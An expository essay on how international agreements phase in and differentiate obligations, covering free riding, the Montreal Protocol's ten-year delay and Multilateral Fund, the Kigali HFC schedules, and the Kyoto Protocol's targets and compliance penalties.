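# Phased and differentiated commitments in international agreements on emissions and on technology limits

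## How agreements spread obligations over time and between countries

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave some developing countries ten more years than other countries to make the cuts. To qualify under the original *Article 5*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, a country had to use less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year, and it could not go above that level during those ten years.

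International agreements often use phased and differentiated commitments, and a single rule can combine the two. A phased commitment becomes more or less strict on dates or conditions that the parties fix in advance. A differentiated commitment varies between countries in size, kind or starting date. A grace period is a fixed time during which a country is a party to an agreement but need not yet meet its limits. Negotiators have built such schedules into agreements on greenhouse gases, aviation, shipping and weapons, and some proposed limits on advanced AI follow the same design. These schedules may bring in countries that would otherwise stay out, or they may postpone the dispute over who pays.

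### Why countries stay out of agreements they would gain from

A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions pays the whole cost of the cut but shares the benefit with the rest of the world. If it counts only its own costs and benefits, it does best when others cut and it does not. Economists call it free riding when someone enjoys a shared benefit without helping to pay for it. A government can stop free riding within its own country by taxing everyone, but nobody has that power over countries, because states are sovereign and, as Nordhaus (2015) stressed in *Climate Clubs*, a treaty binds only those that consent to it.

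Nordhaus's simplest example has ten countries of equal size. Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, so that each country suffers $10 of it. A country acting alone has reason to spend up to $10 to avoid the tonne, although for the world as a whole any measure costing less than $100 is worth taking. If all ten act this way, they price carbon at a tenth of the efficient level. Using the actual sizes of national economies, he put the figure at about 12 percent. Voluntary groups formed to close this gap stay "either small or shallow" in such models, because each new member raises the price that the group ought to charge, and therefore how much any one member saves by leaving.

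Free riding also happens across time, because the generation that emits enjoys the cheap energy while later generations live with the damage. Phased commitments are vulnerable to this because the government that signs is often not the one that has to make the deep cuts.

Some political scientists doubt that free riding explains much. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, found the evidence for it weak relative to its influence, and argued that conflict over who gains and who loses drives climate politics. In a published reply titled *Comment*, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) pointed out that this argument assumes free riding would lead governments to match one another's policies and to do nothing without a formal agreement. Neither prediction holds in the ten-country example, where a country acting alone still prices carbon at $10 whatever the other nine do.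 Climate policies that governments adopt without an agreement are therefore compatible with free riding, though they hardly show that it is the main obstacle. If domestic conflict is the larger obstacle, a grace period may help mostly by giving threatened industries time to adjust, and less as a concession from one government to another.

### Depth and participation

Depth is how far an agreement makes parties depart from what they would have done anyway. Participation is how many of the countries that matter have substantive limits to meet, rather than having only ratified. An agreement's effect depends on the product of the two, so a 40 percent cut by countries with a quarter of world emissions reduces the total by 10 percent, as does a 10 percent cut by every country. In *The Durban Platform*, the law professor Bodansky (2012) added compliance as a third factor and pointed out that strengthening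 one factor can weaken another. Stricter terms may drive countries away or tempt them to cheat, and negotiators can get every country to join by weakening the terms.

In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett predicted that environmental agreements would be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow. Climate negotiators have confirmed this "with depressing regularity", according to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*. A common example of a broad but shallow agreement is the Mediterranean Plan against marine pollution. Governments reached consensus on it by dropping every meaningful restriction on dumping, according to an earlier study quoted by Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, and pollution kept rising.

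Differentiated commitments may avoid the trade-off between how many countries join an agreement and how much it requires of them. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, used a bargaining model to show that the trade-off comes from assuming that all members must set their policies at the same level. When levels can differ, the trade-off disappears for a broad class of problems. A reluctant country can then join on light terms without weakening everyone else's commitments.

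Bernauer and colleagues' statistics on more than 200 global environmental treaties fit this only loosely. Treaties with specific obligations attracted fewer ratifications and treaties that offered assistance attracted more, while monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference. But these results measure only ratification, and a country can ratify a treaty that requires nothing of it. The data also leave out problems so hard that negotiators never produced a treaty, a limit that Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge.

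A phased agreement that starts weak or narrow can do more good than one that starts strict if it leads to greater action later, because warming depends on the sum of emissions over many years. Bodansky described two routes. Governments can start with many countries and light commitments and then deepen the commitments, or start with a few countries and strict commitments and then add more countries. On the second route, polluting industry may move to countries outside the agreement in the meantime. How long an agreement lasts also matters. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* uses a model to compare narrow, deep agreements that last with broad, shallow ones that soon expire.

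### The choices in a schedule

To assign different obligations, negotiators have to sort countries into groups. They can write a list, as they did for the developed countries in Annex I of the 1992 UN climate convention, or use a formula, such as the ozone treaty's threshold of 0.3 kilograms per person. They can also let countries sort themselves. *Equity Lessons from Multilateral Regimes for the New Climate Agreement* (Joffe, Waskow and colleagues, 2013), a survey of such arrangements, notes that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) decide whether they count as developing.

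Rajamani (2015), in *Differentiation in a 2015 Climate Agreement*, compared these methods while governments were preparing for the Paris climate talks. Self-selection respects sovereignty and so may draw more countries in, but it gives the others less assurance that each is doing its share. Lists don't change as countries grow richer. Graduation addresses this by moving a country from a lighter class of obligation to a heavier one, either by its own choice or once it meets set criteria. A country might resist graduation because it can lose benefits as it succeeds. In trade, for example, the United States and the European Union (EU) withdraw their special low tariffs from a developing country's product once its exports pass a benchmark.

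In practice, a formula may be only a starting point for negotiation. In 1997 the Dutch government calculated emission targets for the EU's fifteen members based on the make-up of their electricity, heavy industry and domestic sectors, adjusted the targets in favour of the poorer members, and then gave them to the fifteen to negotiate.

Lighter terms can differ from the standard ones in size, kind or timing. In 2009 the EU set targets of different sizes for the sectors outside its carbon market. Members with below-average incomes could raise their emissions by up to 20 percent over the baseline, the past or projected quantity from which parties measure a cut, while richer members had to cut by more than the average. In the Cancún Agreements of 2010, the pledges differed in kind. Developed countries pledged economy-wide targets, and developing countries pledged "nationally appropriate mitigation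 actions", whose form they chose themselves. The WTO's agriculture agreement varied the timing by allowing developing countries up to ten years to carry out their reductions.

Most of these limits tighten over time. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2016) extended the ozone treaty to a family of refrigerants that warm the climate. Countries on one of its slower tracks may use up to 95 percent of their baseline from 2020 to 2024 and 65 percent from 2025 to 2028, with further steps down to 15 percent from 2036. Some proposals for AI would instead start with a tight cap on the computation used to train a model and raise the cap once a stated condition holds.

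The Kigali steps take effect on dates set in advance. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty with emission targets for developed countries, the first targets ran from 2008 to 2012, and any later targets needed a new agreement. Governments adopted a second round in December 2012 to cover 2013 to 2020. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed, and no third round has followed, according to a July 2025 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice. A scheduled review is a compromise between fixed dates and new negotiations. A later version of the ozone treaty's rule, in UNEP's *Article 5*, keeps the ten-year delay but provides that any changes to the package of controls adopted in London in June 1990 will apply to the delayed countries only after a review.

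A schedule can come with money, penalties, or neither. The ozone treaty has a fund that pays developing countries' extra costs, and it bans trade in the chemicals it controls with countries outside the treaty. Under the Stockholm Convention of 2001, on toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, all parties have the same duties and the poorer ones receive help. In a lecture at IIASA, a research institute in Austria, William Nordhaus argued that Kyoto lost members as soon as cutting emissions became expensive. IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014) quotes his explanation: "There were no penalties for dropping out." He proposes a club of countries that agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

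Even the right combination of phased and differentiated commitments has limits. The trade regime has tried several combinations. In the 1970s countries could choose which new agreements to sign, and many developing countries signed few. The round that created the WTO in 1995 bundled nearly everything into one package for all members, with longer deadlines for poorer ones, and the next round stalled. Joffe and colleagues concluded that some of the discontent came from the particular terms, which negotiators could fix, and some from conflicting interests over matters such as farm subsidies, which better terms would not remove.

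### Common but differentiated responsibilities

In environmental law, the idea behind unequal terms is called common but differentiated responsibilities. It is the principle that all states share a problem but owe different efforts according to their responsibility and capability. Governments adopted it at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. In Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), developed countries acknowledged their particular responsibility because of the pressure their societies put on the global environment and the technology and money they command. The climate convention of the same year turned this principle into guidance for a treaty. Its parties agreed in Article 3 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* that developed countries "should take the lead".

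The preamble to the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC) gives two reasons for treating countries differently. The first is fairness, because developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, and the share of developing countries would have to grow as they met their people's needs. The second is practical, because a global problem calls for "the widest possible cooperation by all countries", and countries join more readily when the terms fit their means. Rajamani accepts both reasons but warns that terms that favour some countries can alienate others, which would offset the gain in participation.

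The fairness argument rests on two measures, past emissions and present means. In 1992 the countries with high past emissions were largely the ones with the most means, but that overlap has since shrunk. In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice cited estimates that developed countries produced 57 percent of the carbon dioxide released by fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, against 28 percent for three developing regions together and 0.4 percent for the least developed countries. Yet about 42 percent of all human greenhouse gas emissions since industrialisation began date from 1990 to 2019, and the court noted that some states that have developed considerably since 1992 now emit heavily and have the means to act. It read the Paris Agreement to mean that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static".

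That reading has not ended the argument. Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026), a critical essay on the opinion, objects that the court acknowledged past responsibility but gave more practical weight to present means. EU members and their allies argue from present means to press other large emitters to do more, while the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a negotiating bloc, argue from history to keep the pressure on rich countries. Small island states need the argument from history when they ask for money and the argument from present means when they ask every large emitter to cut emissions. In 2011 governments disagreed so deeply that they left the principle out of the decision that launched the Paris negotiations. They later restored it with an extra phrase about "different national circumstances", which each side could read its own way. The essay argues that the principle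 has survived because this sort of ambiguity has kept states with opposed interests inside one framework.

### Four tests of a schedule

An agreement can do well on one measure and badly on another, so four questions are worth asking separately.

- Who joined? Ratification is a poor guide. Nearly every state belongs to the climate convention, but by 2012 the Kyoto targets covered less than a quarter of world emissions, by Bodansky's account.
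- Did the later obligations take effect on time? A government gives up little by promising cuts that fall due under its successors, so the dates on which a grace period ends or a cap tightens tell more than the signing ceremony.
- Did behaviour change? The comparison is with business as usual, the emissions that forecasters expect from a country without new policy. Perfect compliance proves little if the target was one that the country would have met anyway. Even a real fall may have another cause: Joffe and colleagues allow that market forces, more than the treaty's fund, may have driven ozone-destroying chemicals out of use.
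- Did the schedule settle the disputed question or move it? This takes the longest to judge, because a deferred dispute can stay quiet until a deadline approaches. The governments that wrote the climate convention agreed in 1992 on who should lead. They set no date or income level at which other countries would have to take on the same duties.

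## The ozone treaty: a ten-year delay for developing countries

Governments did set such a date in the Montreal Protocol, five years before they wrote the climate convention. The ozone treaty first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and halons, which put out fires. These gases break down ozone in the stratosphere, which lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground and cause skin cancer and cataracts. Rich countries had released most of the gases, but a treaty for rich countries alone would not have worked for long. One estimate at the time, cited in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000), was that China and India alone would account for a third of the world's CFC use by 2008.

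### How Article 5 works

The test of 0.3 kilograms per person counted only a country's use of the original CFCs and halons, and a developing country could pass it on joining the treaty or at any later time before 1999. Use here means production plus imports minus exports, with each gas weighted by how strongly it destroys ozone. The version of Article 5 that UNEP now publishes contains no income threshold, so a country does not lose its status by growing rich. The United States has proposed reclassifying China as a developed country, which would bring China's deadlines forward and end its access to the treaty's fund, but China still has its developing-country status.

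During the delay, a country could raise its use to as much as 0.3 kilograms per person. Its baseline for the later cuts was the lower of that limit and its average use in 1995 to 1997. UNEP's *Annex A* gives the dates of those cuts for CFCs.

| | Developed countries | Article 5 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze at baseline | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| Partial cuts | 75% from 1994 | 50% from 2005, 85% from 2007 |
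| Phase-out | 1996 | 2010 |

Developing countries' deadlines fall ten years after developed countries' for the freeze on CFC use and fourteen years after for the phase-out. In 1987 governments agreed only that developed countries would halve their CFC use. In London in 1990, according to NOAA, the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, they agreed to end CFC use by 2000 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones. Two years later, in Copenhagen, they moved the developed countries' date to 1996. Article 5 ties the delay to the London timetable, so the developing countries' date stayed at 2010.

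Under Article 5, developing countries' capacity to comply also "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" that the treaty promises, and on the transfer of technology. A country that cannot meet its limits because this help was inadequate may notify the treaty's secretariat. The other parties must discuss the case at their next meeting and cannot start non-compliance proceedings against that country until they have done so.

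### What came with the delay

The money comes from the Multilateral Fund, which governments created at the London meeting. Rich countries pay into it, and it covers developing countries' incremental costs, meaning what a government or factory spends on the change beyond what it would have spent anyway. The Fund's executive committee has seven members from rich countries and seven from developing countries. If they vote, a decision needs two-thirds of the committee, including a majority of each group. According to DeSombre, rich countries had contributed more than $847 million by early 1999. The committee had by then approved nearly 3,000 projects, which would end the use of about 119,000 weighted tonnes of the gases. The United States at first opposed the Fund because it feared setting a precedent, and every major global environmental agreement of the following decade did include similar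 aid.

Trade rules put pressure on countries that stayed out of the treaty. The 1987 text of UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing the gases from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force in January 1989. From 1993, it also barred developing countries in the treaty from exporting the gases to non-members. The article provided for a ban on imports of products that contain the gases, such as refrigerators. The amended text of *Article 4* extends the import ban to chemicals that governments later added to the treaty.

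Members can also tighten the schedule without a new round of ratification. Adding a new gas requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. For gases already on the list, members can pass an adjustment by a two-thirds vote. It binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. The change from halving CFCs to ending them was an adjustment. By joining, a developing country therefore accepted that a vote could shorten its delay. But since 1990 an adjustment has also needed a majority of the developing countries, so rich countries cannot pass one that most developing countries oppose.

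### Why nearly every country joined

Only 24 countries and the European Community signed the treaty in September 1987. All 198 eligible parties now belong to it. Researchers disagree about how much the delay, the Fund, the trade rules and the arrival of affordable substitutes each contributed to this growth.

The delay was in the text from the start, but it was not enough by itself: before the London meeting, the only major CFC users among developing countries to have joined were Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela. DeSombre argues that the trade ban was not enough either. It threatened countries that needed to buy CFCs, but China and India made their own and could have supplied other countries outside the treaty. In her account, the Fund was the deciding factor. China joined in 1991, India and Brazil in 1992, and almost all other developing countries later. China and India both joined under Article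 5, which gave them the ten-year delay and a claim on the Fund.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, credits the Fund too, but considers the trade restriction the main incentive. Threats to restrict trade often fail because the country that carries them out also hurts itself. Here the members had a reason to follow through, because without the ban CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty and undone the members' cuts. Barrett argues that this made the threat believable, and that members therefore never had to carry it out. He also points to the schedule, which made the cuts permanent and gave developing countries easier limits at first but the same final limits as everyone else.

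India's case supports both accounts. It had planned to expand its CFC production and at first refused to join. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* attributes its change of mind to the promise of payments and to a shrinking market, since India could not trade with countries that had joined. Each new member further reduced the market open to non-members, so a ban that mattered little to India in 1988 could have mattered much more by 1992. The timing does not help distinguish the effects of the two causes, because the import ban took effect in 1990, the same year governments created the Fund.

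DeSombre rejects the more sceptical explanation that the treaty required little in 1987 because substitutes were cheap. The chemical company DuPont had stopped looking for most CFC substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when negotiations were under way. That year an industry group concluded that fully satisfactory alternatives would not arrive "in the foreseeable future". DuPont and other companies announced competitively priced substitutes for some uses in 1988, but many others cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced. Companies developed them because the treaty guaranteed buyers. A US tax on CFCs, which began at $1.37 a pound in 1990 and reached $5.35 by 1995, closed much of the price gap.

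Barrett agrees that the treaty made a large difference, but he calls the starting conditions unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, replacing the gases cost little compared with the damage, and the companies that made them were well placed to sell the replacements. Some economists went further and argued that the treaty only formalised what countries would have done anyway. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by comparing expected CFC emissions with and without cooperation, and concluded that the treaty had a real effect.

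Mostafa Tolba, who led UNEP during the negotiations, defended the delay for developing countries partly on the ground that they would pay less once rich countries had developed the substitutes and made them at scale. Andersen, Hu and colleagues (2025) give this account in *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* and report that his reasoning held up well for spray cans, where the replacements turned out cheaper than CFCs. Many developing countries switched sooner than they had to.

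I find no way to rank the Fund above the trade rules, or the reverse, from this record.

The evidence on the delay is clearer. Most developing countries declined it when it was offered without funding, but DeSombre doubts that the treaty would have been politically possible without the delay.

### What happened during the delay and after it

DeSombre, writing just after the 1999 freeze took effect, worried most that large developing countries would refuse to make the cuts. They had expanded production during the 1990s. By 1999 China made 90 percent of the world's halons, and global halon emissions were rising by 3 percent a year even though rich countries had stopped production. Malaysia said it would have to postpone its CFC phase-out unless it got more money.

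Under the treaty's rules, this growth gave countries higher limits later. For example, if a country used 100 tonnes of CFCs in 1990 and 200 tonnes a year from 1995 to 1997, its baseline was 200 tonnes, and the 50 percent cut of 2005 only returned it to its 1990 level. This is baseline inflation, which occurs when negotiators set a baseline in future years and a country can raise its later limit by using more in those years. The alternative baseline of 0.3 kilograms per person capped the gain at a high level. For a country of 1.2 billion people, about China's population at the time, the cap was 360,000 tonnes a year, three times the amount that all the Fund's projects up to early 1999 were meant to eliminate.

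The Fund strengthened the incentive, because a country that built more capacity could expect help converting it. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The rules allowed this until the executive committee changed them. The Fund would then pay to close or convert a plant only if the country showed that its total use of the gas would fall, and it would pay nothing for plants built after August 1995.

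Different deadlines also created a black market. Factories in developing countries could legally make CFCs after 1996, when rich countries had to stop using new ones, and Russia missed its deadline. In some US ports, CFCs were second only to narcotics in the value of smuggled goods, and industry estimates put the illegal share at up to 20 percent of CFCs in use. Most of the demand came from garages that refilled old car air conditioners, so DeSombre expected it to fade as the cars wore out. She also thought the US tax on CFCs, which made smuggling profitable, had done far more good than harm by speeding up the switch away from them.

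Her larger worry proved mostly unfounded. Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), and the ozone layer is recovering. The most serious known breach came after the delay had ended. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although all production should have stopped in 2010. Governments had not reported this production, which scientists discovered by measuring the air. Other researchers traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after 2018.

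Members have rarely punished a country. They suspended a country's trading rights for the first time in November 2025, when they barred North Korea from trading hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 2025). HCFCs were the first replacements for many CFCs and do less damage to ozone. Developing countries must phase them out by 2030, apart from a small allowance, mainly for servicing old equipment.

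### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers then switched from HCFCs to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but can warm the climate thousands of times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing HFCs under the treaty, and governments agreed to do so in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. This time they split the developing countries into two groups. India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states have later deadlines than the other group, which contains nearly all the rest, including China.

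| | Earlier group | Later group |
|---|---|---|
| HFC baseline years | 2020–22 | 2024–26 |
| Freeze at baseline | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% from 2029 | 10% from 2032 |
| Second cut | 30% from 2035 | 20% from 2037 |
| Third cut | 50% from 2040 | 30% from 2042 |
| Final cut | 80% from 2045 | 85% from 2047 |

The later group's final cut is deeper, but its schedule allows more total use, relative to its baseline, for many decades. The yearly limits from 2028 to 2046 add up to 12.8 times the earlier group's annual baseline and 16 times the later group's. From 2047 the later group's yearly limit is 5 percentage points lower than the earlier group's, and at that rate it would take 64 years to make up the difference. Most of the later group's reduction also comes in a single step in 2047, when its limit drops from 70 percent of the baseline to 15 percent, three decades after governments agreed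 to the schedule in Kigali.

Baseline inflation is a larger problem for HFCs than it was for CFCs. A developing country's HFC baseline is its average use over the three baseline years plus 65 percent of its HCFC baseline, all measured by warming effect. An extra tonne used in one of the three years therefore raises the baseline by a third of a tonne, and the limit for every later year rises in proportion. For the later group, this adds up to more than five extra tonnes of permitted use by 2046, compared with a little over two under the same calculation for CFCs. The extra allowance helps a country only if it would otherwise reach its limits. Growth in the baseline years does not prove that a government was trying to raise its baseline, since demand for cooling is growing anyway. India's last baseline year is 2026.

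Part of the formula uses a developing country's HCFC baseline, which is its average use in 2009 and 2010, so a country that used more HCFCs then gets a higher HFC limit now. Unusually low use in a baseline year can reduce the limit. The pandemic reduced HFC use in some countries during 2020 to 2022, and in 2023 the parties had to make a decision about the effect on those countries' baselines.

Baselines also affect funding estimates. The treaty's expert panel used them, as instructed, to estimate what the Fund would need for 2027 to 2029. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) reports that Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States wanted estimates based on what countries actually use, and that Australia and the United States thought the previous package had far exceeded needs. China, Indonesia and others wanted the Fund to match the panel's figures.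 By November the panel put the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

Governments settled on $695 million, roughly half of that, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to a second allAfrica report, *Rwanda*. That large leftover sum supports the donors' claim that the Fund had more than it could spend. But Article 5 makes developing countries' duties depend on adequate help, so any real shortfall would give them grounds to miss their limits.

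By mid-November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment. Iran, Iraq and Qatar, three of the ten countries with the longest delay, were among the 22 that had not, so extra time has not been enough to get them to ratify. India ratified in 2021. The amendment's own ban on HFC trade with non-members does not begin until 2033, so most countries joined well before it could affect them, though some may have had it in mind.

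It is too early to judge compliance, since the earlier group's freeze dates only from 2024 and the later group has no limit yet. The parties are already worried about a discrepancy in emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making an HCFC. The amount in the air implies yearly emissions 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes higher than reports and estimates from industry can explain. Because HFC-23 is such a strong greenhouse gas, the gap is equivalent to well over 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The treaty's experts have found no new source to explain it.

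### The argument that the delay now hurts developing countries

Andersen and colleagues argue that the delay helped developing countries in the 1990s but now works against them. The Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, which campaigns for faster HFC cuts, published their paper in October 2025. In 1987 rich countries made most of the products, owned the laboratories and had the money, so waiting let developing countries avoid the cost of being first. Today developing countries supply about 90 percent of the world's cooling equipment, and China alone supplies about 80 percent. Chinese companies already make models with less harmful refrigerants for Europe, which restricts older refrigerants.

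On this account, the harm falls on the buyers of old technology. While a country's HFC limits are loose, manufacturers can keep selling it air conditioners that they could no longer sell elsewhere. These are cheaper to buy but use more electricity, and they need the old refrigerant for as long as they run. At the treaty's meetings, Ghana has complained of such dumping on behalf of African countries. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* notes that a 2020 study by the institute and CLASP, an organisation that works on appliance efficiency, found this dumping in ten African markets.

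China's own market is the paper's best evidence that moving early can be beneficial. Room air conditioners there have largely switched from the refrigerant R-410A to R-32, far ahead of the Kigali dates, because R-32 is cheaper to make and more efficient in hot weather. R-32 has about a third of the warming effect of R-410A, but it is still an HFC. According to the paper, however, a faster schedule would hurt one group, the companies that make the fluorocarbons.

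Similar complaints date back almost to the start of the delay. In 1997 Stella Papasavva and William Moomaw argued that the delay encouraged chemical companies from rich countries to set up joint ventures in developing countries, which then used more CFCs than they otherwise would have. DeSombre took the argument seriously but thought no treaty was realistic without staggered dates.

Some manufacturers have answered the charge of dumping, according to Andersen and colleagues, who disagree with their replies. One reply is that the treaty should not influence which products companies sell, as long as countries keep to their schedules. Another is that importing governments should set efficiency standards and ban old refrigerants themselves. Andersen and colleagues call this blaming the victims, because manufacturers often lobby those same governments against strict standards. Several governments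 with long delays also disagree with the institute. At the 2025 meeting, India, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain stressed how hard the HFC cuts would be, especially in very hot countries, and asked for adequate funding.

The manufacturers' second reply has some force. The delay allows a country to wait but does not require it to, and China did not wait. If faster change is cheaper over the life of a machine, a government can require it now through appliance standards and keep the later treaty date as a fallback. The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) makes this case for India, where air conditioners can use a third of electricity on hot summer nights and machines bought before the first cut in 2032 may run well into the 2030s. The paper's argument is stronger for small importing countries, which may lack the staff to test products and reject them at the border. Exporting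 countries can help them without changing the delay, and the EU has started to do this by banning exports of certain cooling equipment that companies may not sell within the EU.

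## The Kyoto Protocol: targets for rich countries only

At their first conference, in Berlin in the spring of 1995, the parties to the climate convention agreed to negotiate emission limits for developed countries by 1997 and to introduce no new commitments for other countries. This decision, the Berlin Mandate, settled which countries would have targets under the Kyoto Protocol more than two years before governments agreed on the size of those targets.

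### The Berlin Mandate and the list

In practice, "developed countries" meant those listed in Annex I of the 1992 convention. These were the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, along with Russia and the eastern European countries that were moving to market economies.

Nobody at Berlin proposed a date for developing countries to take on limits. The small island states had the strictest plan, which would have required Annex I countries to cut carbon dioxide to 20 percent below 1990 levels by 2005, but they asked for nothing new from developing countries. Germany had circulated a paper that divided developing countries into categories with different commitments, and the developing countries rejected it. China said it could not accept new categories, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 March* (1995). The deadlock eased when India, which had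 previously opposed a protocol, gathered 72 developing countries without the oil exporters and drafted a mandate. On the last night Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister and president of the conference, went back and forth between separate rooms of developing-country and OECD ministers until six in the morning.

Some governments that accepted the exemption expected it to be temporary. Germany's delegate argued that other states would take on commitments at an appropriate time, but only if industrialised countries agreed to cut first. The mandate suggested 2005, 2010 and 2020 as possible dates for Annex I limits and gave no date for other countries.

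The main difference from the ozone treaty is that Kyoto set no dates for developing countries to take on limits. A developing country that joined the ozone treaty under Article 5 knew when its delay would end. That treaty could do without a rule for graduation, because its limits reached the whole group on fixed dates, however rich a country had become. Kyoto had no rule for graduation either. A country could enter Annex I only if the parties amended the list. They had to seek consensus first, and if that failed they could amend it by a three-quarters vote, but the change bound only those that accepted it. The convention also called for the approval of the country concerned, so graduation was close to voluntary. Croatia, Slovenia, Malta and a few other small European states joined the list, but South Korea and Mexico, which became OECD members in the 1990s, did not.

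### The targets for 2008 to 2012

When governments met in Kyoto in December 1997, they disagreed widely on the size of the cuts. The European Union wanted a 15 percent reduction from 1990 levels by 2010 and Japan wanted 5 percent, both for three gases. The United States proposed only a return to 1990 levels, for six gases (Congressional Research Service, *Global Climate Change Treaty*). They settled on an overall cut of about 5 percent, with a separate target for each country.

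| Change from baseline, average of 2008–12 | Countries |
|---|---|
| 8% cut | European Community, several eastern European countries |
| 7% cut | United States |
| 6% cut | Canada, Hungary, Japan, Poland |
| 5% cut | Croatia |
| No change | New Zealand, Russia, Ukraine |
| 1% rise | Norway |
| 8% rise | Australia |
| 10% rise | Iceland |

The EU then divided its 8 percent cut among its fifteen members, with targets ranging from a 28 percent cut for Luxembourg to a 27 percent rise for Portugal. A country could also meet its target by buying unused allowances from another Annex I country, or credits from projects that reduced emissions in developing countries.

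The former Soviet bloc had a large surplus of emission allowances to sell. Its heavy industry had collapsed after 1990, so targets set at 1990 levels allowed Russia and Ukraine to emit far more than they were likely to. The rules also let countries moving to a market economy choose an earlier baseline. Poland used 1988, and Hungary used its average for 1985 to 1987, before its industrial output fell. Critics called the surplus "hot air" because buyers could emit more even though the sellers had made no effort to emit less.

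These lenient terms helped bring the protocol into force. It needed ratification by 55 countries, including Annex I countries that had produced at least 55 percent of the group's carbon dioxide in 1990. Once the United States pulled out, the others could not reach that share without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

### The United States stays out

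On 25 July 1997, five months before Kyoto, the US Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to none (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). The Senate advised against signing any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy, or that set new limits for Annex I countries without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period". In the preamble, it warned that developing countries' emissions could pass those of the OECD countries as early as 2015 (U.S. Senate, *S. Res. 98*, 1997).

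A mild limit on developing countries would have met the first condition of the US Senate's Byrd-Hagel resolution, which did not require equal cuts, as long as it applied in the same years as the limits on rich countries. A ten-year delay like the ozone treaty's would probably not have met it, because developing countries' first limits would have started after the first period ended. In *Sustainable Cooperation in Global Climate Policy*, Bosetti and Frankel later tried to satisfy both sides by proposing binding targets for developing countries that at first only matched business as usual.

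The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it in a letter to four senators (White House, *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig*, 2001). He objected that Kyoto "exempts 80 percent of the world" and would damage the economy. The 80 percent figure fits the exempt countries' share of population better than their share of emissions.

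It is hard to judge how much the exemption mattered, because the senators and Bush always cited it together with cost. In *I Beg to Differ*, Susan Biniaz (2017) calls Kyoto's stark divide a major reason that the United States stayed out. She had been the State Department's lead climate lawyer since 1989, so her account is well informed, but it comes from one side of the negotiations. The Senate was worried about jobs and might have refused a 7 percent cut even if China had accepted a limit. Because of the exemption, though, no senator had to defend that refusal on cost alone.

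### A penalty that a country could keep postponing

Under Kyoto's compliance rules, a country that exceeded its allowance in one period would lose 1.3 times the excess from its allowance in the next. For example, a country that was allowed to emit 500 million tonnes from 2008 to 2012 but emitted 550 million would lose 65 million tonnes from its next allowance. The extra 30 percent works like interest of a little over 5 percent a year for five years.

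The penalty is weak because the country helps negotiate the allowance from which it is deducted. If the country would otherwise have accepted 480 million tonnes for the second period, it can hold out for 545 million, and the deduction brings it back to 480. It can also refuse a second target altogether. Or it can accept the deduction and overshoot again, so that the 65 million tonnes it still owes becomes 84.5 million in the third period. The amount owed keeps growing, but there is no final date by which the country must make it up. The economist Barrett has long made this criticism of Kyoto.

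The other penalties were weak too. A country in breach had to write a plan for returning to compliance, and it lost the right to sell allowances, which matters little to a country that has too few. The protocol also required an amendment before any penalty could be legally binding, and the parties never adopted one.

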